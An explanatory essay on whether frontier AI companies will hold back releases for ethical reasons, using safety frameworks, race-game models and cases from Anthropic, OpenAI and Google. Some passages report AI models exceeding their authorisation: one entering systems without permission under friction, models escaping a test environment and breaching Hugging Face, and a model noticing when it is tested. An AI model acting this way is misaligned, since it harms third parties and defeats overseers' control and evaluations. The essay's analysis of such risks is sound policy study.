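# Will AI companies restrain themselves on ethical grounds, and which institutions help?

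## What it means for an AI company to hold back on ethical grounds

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two examples. Since 2023, several such companies have published promises to hold a model back if it proves too dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that some analysts doubt any leading company would slow down if doing so gave rivals an advantage.

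In the simplest case, a company has finished a model that is better than anything on sale, but its own testers find that the model sometimes enters computer systems without permission when a task gets difficult. A fix might take two months, and a rival will have a comparable model in three or four weeks. The company can release the model now and fix it later, release it only to a few customers it trusts, or wait and perhaps lose sales to the rival.

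OpenAI faced something close to this in September 2026, when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope and authorisation its user had given it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task meets friction. The new model's selling point was that it was better than its predecessors at persisting.

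### Who decides, and what there is to hold back

A deployment decision is a company's choice about whether to make a model available, including inside the company, and if so when, to whom and on what terms. Frontier companies usually tie that choice to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and other leading companies followed, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts.

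OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability: High, which could amplify known routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never intends to sell it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a model. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, approve or reject the recommendation and so have the final say on release, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

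Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a trust whose members should have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The duty to balance these interests still lets directors release a risky model if they judge that the balance favours it.

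Withholding a release is the most visible way for a company to hold back, but it can also refuse a customer, or accept the customer and forbid a use. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News reported. A company can also keep a model from its own employees. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public.

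A company can also postpone a training run, the computation that produces a model. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A postponed training run is less visible to customers than a delayed product, and most of its commercial cost comes months later.

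### Four reasons for the same act

Voluntary restraint means giving up something profitable when no law requires it. This excludes postponing a model that keeps crashing, since the company gives up little it could have sold, and obeying a court order, since the company has no choice. Whether a company gives up the profit depends partly on the fines, liability, and loss of customers, staff and reputation it expects from a release, and on how much weight its leaders give to harm. Only the last of these is an ethical reason, since the others would matter even to leaders with no conscience.

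On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by about six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. A company could delay pretraining like this for any of four reasons.

Amodei's stated reason for the delay was conscience. He said that no particular incident had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the strict sense, a company acts from conscience if it would have waited even knowing that nobody would reward it for waiting or punish it for going ahead.

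A chief executive who cared only about the share price could have ordered the same six-week delay out of long-run self-interest. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also told them that it expected the market to reward reliable and secure systems, as Wang and Soni reported. Amodei also cites recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He writes that many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies take more interest in the practice.

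A company may also wait because its rivals have agreed to wait too. Anthropic announced the November delay alone, but agreement among rivals has shaped other promises. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators are outside safety assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its own staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the share prospectus that, evaluators aside, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay is some evidence against his reading, but at six weeks it is only a small test.

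Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. If Congress made such a wait compulsory, a company that waited 60 days would be complying with the law, and nobody could infer much about its ethics from the wait. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar distinction in its own documents. One framework explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those requirements.

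A company's reason for holding back matters even when the act is the same, mainly because each reason fails under different conditions. Self-interested restraint ends when customers stop paying for caution, and an agreement may collapse when one party breaks it. A legal duty can outlast both if someone enforces it. Restraint based on conscience depends on particular people staying in charge and not persuading themselves to abandon it.

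Outsiders still disagree about Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of hiding a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that Anthropic was frightening the public to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. People were still making the charge in June 2026, when Amodei asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a more useful objection. He grants, at least for argument's sake, that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still does not want the company that is winning the AI race to set its pace. Anthropic could be sincere and also gain commercially, so proof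 of one would not disprove the other.

### Five questions to ask of a real case

Conduct is easier to check than motive. Five questions get most of the way:

1. Was the restraint costly?
2. Did the company choose it before harm or after?
3. Did outside pressure force it?
4. Did rivals match it?
5. Did it last?

Restraint that costs a company nothing is hard to tell from advertising. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay is nearly a quarter of six months, although older models go on selling in the meantime. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

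Investors did not obviously agree, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock the same day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of the episode. Its better argument is that Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay cost little in current sales. Smaller-scale research also continued through the pause and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay probably did cost something, but nobody outside the company can yet say how much.

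OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 was partly a response to harm and partly a precaution against it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. Separately, tests suggested that Astra, a model then still in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Restraint after an accident is weaker evidence of a company's ethics, because by then customers and regulators are likely to be pressing for restraint too.

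Outside pressure can contribute to a company's decision without forcing it. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Neither event can have caused the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing of 26 October, as Tech Trenches points out. But criticism had been building for months and may have contributed. "Forced" is best kept for cases where the company had no tolerable alternative, such as when it faced a regulator's order or a walkout it could not survive.

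A company gives up more when its rivals don't match its restraint, so unmatched restraint is better evidence of conscience. It may also protect the public less, because a competitor can supply the same dangerous capability a few weeks later. OpenAI partly matched Anthropic's restraint. It had paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and on the day of Amodei's essay its leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They gave no numerical threshold or timetable, according to Tech Trenches.

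The length of a delay can also mislead. A delay that ends because the safeguards now work has succeeded, so the test is whether the company met its condition or rewrote it. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached the third of its AI Safety Levels, it would define the fourth and the warning signs that a model was approaching it. Obsolete reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released a model under third-level protections without having published those warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked and that its current policy contained thresholds for the fourth. Even if both accounts are accurate, the promise did not survive in its original form. The delay of November 2026 has a similar weakness, because Anthropic alone judges when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin.

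### Why the question weighs more here than in most industries

Outsiders can buy many products and take them apart, but they can't inspect a frontier model under development. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run. The company probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators ought to narrow this gap, but according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have so far not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies also have an incomplete view of their own models. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic warned investors that a model may notice it is being tested, which limits what the company can learn about its safety.

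Legislators move more slowly than engineers. In another essay, Amodei worried that early policy steps were at least a year out of step with the technology. He has an interest in how the rules turn out, but he is also arguing here against relying on companies like his own. In the November essay, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, a line Mowshowitz found conclusive. Until binding rules catch up, companies still make some decisions that a regulator would make in another industry.

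AI companies can also harm people who never bought their products. Hugging Face suffered a breach because of a test OpenAI was running, and it did not need to be a customer to be exposed. Anthropic's IPO filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, called this a governance issue with potentially societal consequences. Market pressure represents non-customers poorly because, unlike customers, they can't punish a careless supplier by taking their business elsewhere.

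Employees can see more than any of these people, and they don't have to wait for a law. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can try to change it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Whistleblowing means that an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In practice these categories overlap. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, which is exit, and later spoke at the protest outside its headquarters, as Nolan reported. He was still trying to change the company, but by then he had given up his access to its systems and whatever say he had in what it trained next.

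## How competition changes what a willing company can do

Leaders who sincerely want to hold a model back still have to guess what their rivals will do, because holding back hurts their company more if a rival goes ahead. Suppose two equally strong companies each have a finished model and must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one company's payoff, meaning how good each outcome is for it, and the same table applies to the other company. The numbers are illustrative.

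| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 5 | 1 |
| Company releases | 7 − h | 5 − h |

Here h is everything the company itself expects to lose by releasing, including the weight its leaders give to harm. It is zero if nobody can punish the company and its leaders don't care about harm.

If the company expects its rival to wait, it gets 5 by waiting and 7 − h by releasing, so it does better by releasing when h is below 2. If it expects its rival to release, it gets 1 by waiting and 5 − h by releasing, so it does better by releasing when h is below 4.

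Each company therefore does better by releasing when h is below 2, whatever the other does. If h is 1, both release and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve it, because a company that breaks the promise while its rival keeps it gets 6.

When h is between 2 and 4, each company prefers to wait if the other will wait, and to release if the other will release. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. With h at 3, each company gets 5 if both wait and 2 if both release, while a company that releases alone gets 4 and one that waits alone gets 1. A company's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to wait. If it puts that probability at p, waiting is worth 1 + 4p on average and releasing is worth 5 − h + 2p, so waiting is better when p is above (4 − h)/2.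 That threshold is 50% when h is 3, and 75% when h is 2.5.

When h is above 4, both companies hold back and neither needs to trust the other.

Real companies are unlikely to have the same h. Suppose a conscientious company has an h of 3 and its rival has an h of 1. The rival will release whatever the conscientious company does, so the conscientious company gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. It therefore releases, although it would have waited if its rival also had an h of 3. It would need an h above 4 to wait alone.

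### When the danger falls on everyone

In the table, only a company that releases bears h. But a bad enough accident would also hurt a company that waited, as Anthropic told its investors. One way to represent this is to subtract a shared loss, k, from both companies' payoffs if either releases. If the rival holds back, a company then gains by releasing only when h + k is below 2. If the rival releases, the company loses k whatever it does, so the threshold for h stays at 4. A shared danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but however large it is, it gives a company no reason to wait once the company is sure its rival will release.

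*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, describes the same structure in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither side builds it, nothing happens. Otherwise, the first to build it either wins or loses control, and losing control is a disaster for both sides. If disaster is D times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, once the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + D). That threshold is 50% if D is 1, but only 10% if D is 9. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more. A commenter objected that decision-makers might value winning far more than the essay assumes, because they hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. That would lower D and raise the threshold.

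*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, all the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would slow their rivals too. That motive differs from the regulatory capture that Sacks alleged.

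*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three cases as in the worked example. At low risk the firms can't sustain a slowdown, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk constant racing is no longer stable. In one intermediate case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing at once, but a profit-maximising leader will race to avoid even that loss. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if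 they also cared about harm to society.

The assumptions that there are two players and that safety advances by itself are both simplifications. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, lists both among its limitations. AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, so a company that slows down might also speed up progress on safety.

### Rivalry, numbers and information

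Companies also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

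Each team cuts its safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle at s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher ceiling means more safety, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. With µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

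| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely if neither knows its own progress or the other's, but not if they do know, because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without taking risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so the leader takes few precautions when a rival is close.

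Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival can respond. They suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing that progress early. The two results differ mainly because the teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other. AI companies release new systems repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation. Even so, a company that learns its rival is three weeks behind could be tempted to skip a test.

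Some evidence comes from experiments with people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, taken from Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always pays more in that round, but it builds up the risk of a setback that only the eventual winner faces. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Laboratory players risk far less than a company does, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

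### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that would make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. Each condition corresponds to a number in the worked example.

| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
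|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | a high p |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot by cooperating | raise the 5 for waiting together |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | raise the 1 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting the other's restraint | lower 7 − h |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | lower 5 − h |

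Improving one condition can make up for weakness in another. With h at 3, a company needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will wait. If loyal customers raised the company's payoff for waiting alone from 1 to 2, waiting would be at least as good as releasing, however little it trusted its rival. A higher h helps with both of the last two conditions.

Askell and colleagues think modelling competition as a single round makes the problem look harder than it is. Companies that compete repeatedly can reward each other for restraint and punish those that don't show it, and one company's trust can encourage others to trust it in return. But if AI progressed so fast that one company could gain a decisive lead in a single step, the others might have no later chance to punish it. Companies may also disagree about whether one of them has kept to an agreement, since careful development is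 a matter of degree.

Other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, also reward speed but don't have a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for pharmaceuticals is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which means a higher h in the example.

### Does the winner take all?

The temptation to release depends on how much a company gains by going first and how much it loses by coming second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a common view that AI increasingly resembles a winner-takes-all contest, in which the first company to reach key capabilities captures most of the reward. If that view is wrong, the worked example overstates the pressure to release. Suppose releasing alone is worth 6 − h instead of 7 − h, and waiting alone is worth 3 instead of 1. The two thresholds then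 fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, so a company with an h of 2.5 would wait even without assurance from its rival.

So far the market looks more like this gentler version. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper listed by the University of Maryland, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and did not find a winner-takes-all market. The OECD calculates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which would be unlikely if one company controlled the market. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject two arguments for expecting a monopoly: that training is expensive while answering a question is cheap, and that more users bring more data, which improves the models and attracts more users.

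Data on today's market can't settle what would happen if one company built an AI that greatly sped up its own research. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that even then no single company might win, if several developers reach that capability at about the same time or if spies and independent discovery spread it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, treats the winner's advantage as an adjustable number because so much depends on it.

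Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may compete forever just to stay ahead, with no final winner, and that even a moderate advantage from being first puts pressure on safety. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a company can lose a lot by falling behind even if it could catch up later.

### "If we stop, someone worse will do it"

Companies and their defenders often justify going ahead by pointing to a more dangerous rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a version from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently. For a company, the argument needs four premises:

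1. A rival would do the same thing about as soon if the company stopped.
2. The rival would do it more dangerously.
3. The company's system would replace the rival's, so that the world would not get both.
4. The company's presence in the race does not make its rivals hurry or cut corners.

When all four are true, the argument is good. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 20% chance. If the race ends when one company finishes, and the careful company can finish first, it halves the risk by going ahead. But if both companies release and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 28%, compared with 20% if the careful company had stayed out. The argument is therefore strongest in a winner-takes-all race and much weaker in a market where several companies sell similar models. A company could still say that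 its safety research or its influence on the law makes up for the added risk, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

The first premise is often only partly true. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, racing takes them 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. It still achieves more than the replacement argument allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one firm's credible commitment to caution should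 lead others to slow down. Gan warns, however, that the response depends on how the industry divides the prize, so it may not always help.

The experiment on falling behind counts against the fourth premise. If people who are losing take more risks, a careful company that pulls ahead may make its rivals more dangerous. The careful company can then cite their recklessness as a reason to speed up further.

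The argument can also justify almost anything, because it compares a company only with a worse rival. A company could release a system with a 40% chance of disaster on the grounds that its rival's has a 41% chance. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues describe a company that thinks its own system is worse than no system at all but releases it because it expects the rival's to be worse. Two rivals can each make the argument about the other, although at most one of them can be right about whose system is safer. A company can guard against this by saying in advance which rival it means, how soon that rival would act, and how much worse the result would be. It also needs to say what level of danger would make it stop anyway, because otherwise the argument would allow any level of risk as long as a rival looked worse.

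### The business case for caution

A company might hold back even if its leaders cared only about money. An accident can damage its reputation, and Askell and colleagues note that customers who can judge safety will pay less for unsafe products or avoid them. But customers can rarely judge the safety of an AI system before something goes wrong. And if a careless company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, it harms careful companies too, so their own caution protects them less.

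Business customers are better placed to demand safety than individuals, because they can test products and write conditions into contracts. They have good reason to insist that a model doesn't leak their data or damage their systems, but less reason to pay for protecting strangers. A model that breaks into another company's computers to finish a task may look productive to the customer who set the task. Demand from businesses will therefore probably improve reliability more than the safety of people outside the contract.

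Liability is supposed to protect those outsiders by making a company pay for harming them. It works best when courts can trace the harm to one company and that company can afford to pay for it. A company worth $100 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage faces an expected bill of at most $1 billion, although the expected damage is $10 billion. Courts will also struggle to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Fines have some of the same limits, but a regulator can act before the harm happens.

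The recruiting advantage Amodei describes depends on candidates being able to tell which companies are responsible. *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, another paper listed by the University of Maryland, looked at workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor after three states banned employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct. It supports the idea that the agreements discourage workers from sharing bad news and so make it harder for better employers to stand out. The study isn't about AI companies, but the problem is likely to be worse where much of the work is secret. A company can also attract candidates with a promise and break it after they join.

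A large lead gives a company time to be careful, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. But a company usually has to race to get a lead, and it may have to keep racing to hold it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader pauses for its rival to catch up only when safety research isn't too far behind. When safety research is far behind, and a pause would do the most good, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

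## What AI companies have done when restraint was costly

At least two companies had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and both had decided not to sell them.

### Two chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a language model made for conversation, in May 2021. Two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public. Executives refused because they thought it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness, and both developers left that year to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. After ChatGPT became popular, employees asked at a meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Google's leaders replied that a chatbot that made things up would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. About two months later, in February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA,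 and it began giving the public access in March.

Google lost two leading researchers and probably its lead in chatbots by holding back. It did so before any serious harm had occurred and without being forced by outsiders, but OpenAI didn't do the same, and Google changed course soon after ChatGPT succeeded. The first advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot, contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google's leaders had been right about the danger to its reputation, but they went ahead because they had come to see waiting as the greater danger. Google acted much like the company in the assurance game that holds back only while it expects its rival to do the same.

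Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The delay may have been very costly, since ChatGPT became widely known in the meantime. It was voluntary, and it too came before any known harm. It also ended only after a rival had released a system first, but by then Anthropic's reason for waiting had largely gone, because others had already started the race. Anthropic's restraint delayed public access to such a system by less than a year, until OpenAI released something similar.

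### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the policy's requirements. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model reached the third level if, for example, access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required security measures before Anthropic trained or stored such a model, and further measures before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause or delay perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

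Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that another company's dangerous language model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. In the worked example, a company behaves this way when its expected loss from releasing, h, is above 4. It then waits regardless of what its rival does.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a conditional one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

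| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | For highly capable models, if it has a significant lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| Whether rivals' models count | No | Yes |
| What it must publish | The safety levels and its rules for testing models | A report on risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

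"Highly capable" has a demanding definition, currently a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic and a careless rival were each a month away from such a model, Anthropic would have no significant lead and its rival would have no strong safeguards, so neither promise would apply. Anthropic might still wait, but it has not promised to, and the pressure to release is greatest in a close race against a careless rival.

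Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

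In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more generally that if a careful company pauses and its rivals don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation led to the decision.

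This is the replacement argument that the 2023 footnote was meant to rule out, and it depends on the same premises as before. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had put the third level's protections in place in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, which means it gave up the promise before keeping it became expensive.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call version 3 the most significant update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy so far. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He still gave the company credit for saying so openly, which he thought was better than quietly breaking a promise just before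 a release. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but one participant in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the old version had plainly been presented as unconditional, which made the change "massive".

Anthropic now promises to match a rival's safeguards if they are strong, whereas under its old policy it would have paused whether or not its rivals were careful. In an assurance game, this conditional promise gives rivals a reason to be careful. But it applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" of its competitors' safety, and AI companies keep much of that evidence secret.

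Anthropic also added a requirement to explain the comparison whenever it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other companies' models. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the risk report. These rules make the replacement argument harder to use casually, but they don't set a level of danger at which it no longer justifies going ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, kept the appendix on competitors.

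The original promise does moderately well on the five questions. Anthropic made it before any catastrophe and without a legal order, and it led to real engineering work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, so rivals matched at least its form. But the unconditional part of the promise lasted less than two and a half years, and competition was one of the main reasons it ended.

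### How OpenAI and Google changed their rules

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may relax its own requirements if another frontier company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

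The third condition matters most. If a rival has already made a dangerous ability freely available, a second supplier might add little risk, and a company could honestly conclude that strict safeguards on its own model no longer protect anybody. But a second supplier can also add risk, since one company's safeguards may fail where the other's hold. OpenAI makes this judgement about its own product while it is losing sales to the rival. The clause would be much safer if an outsider had to agree before OpenAI lowered its safeguards.

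So far OpenAI's best-known changes have gone the other way. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after the breach of Hugging Face and the warning signs about its Astra model (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It will be worth checking whether the new version keeps the clause on rivals, which would matter most in the next close race.

Google retreated from limits on what customers may do with AI. In 2018, after staff protested against its military work, Google published principles promising not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. Google also said that it lacked some of the required government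 certifications.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

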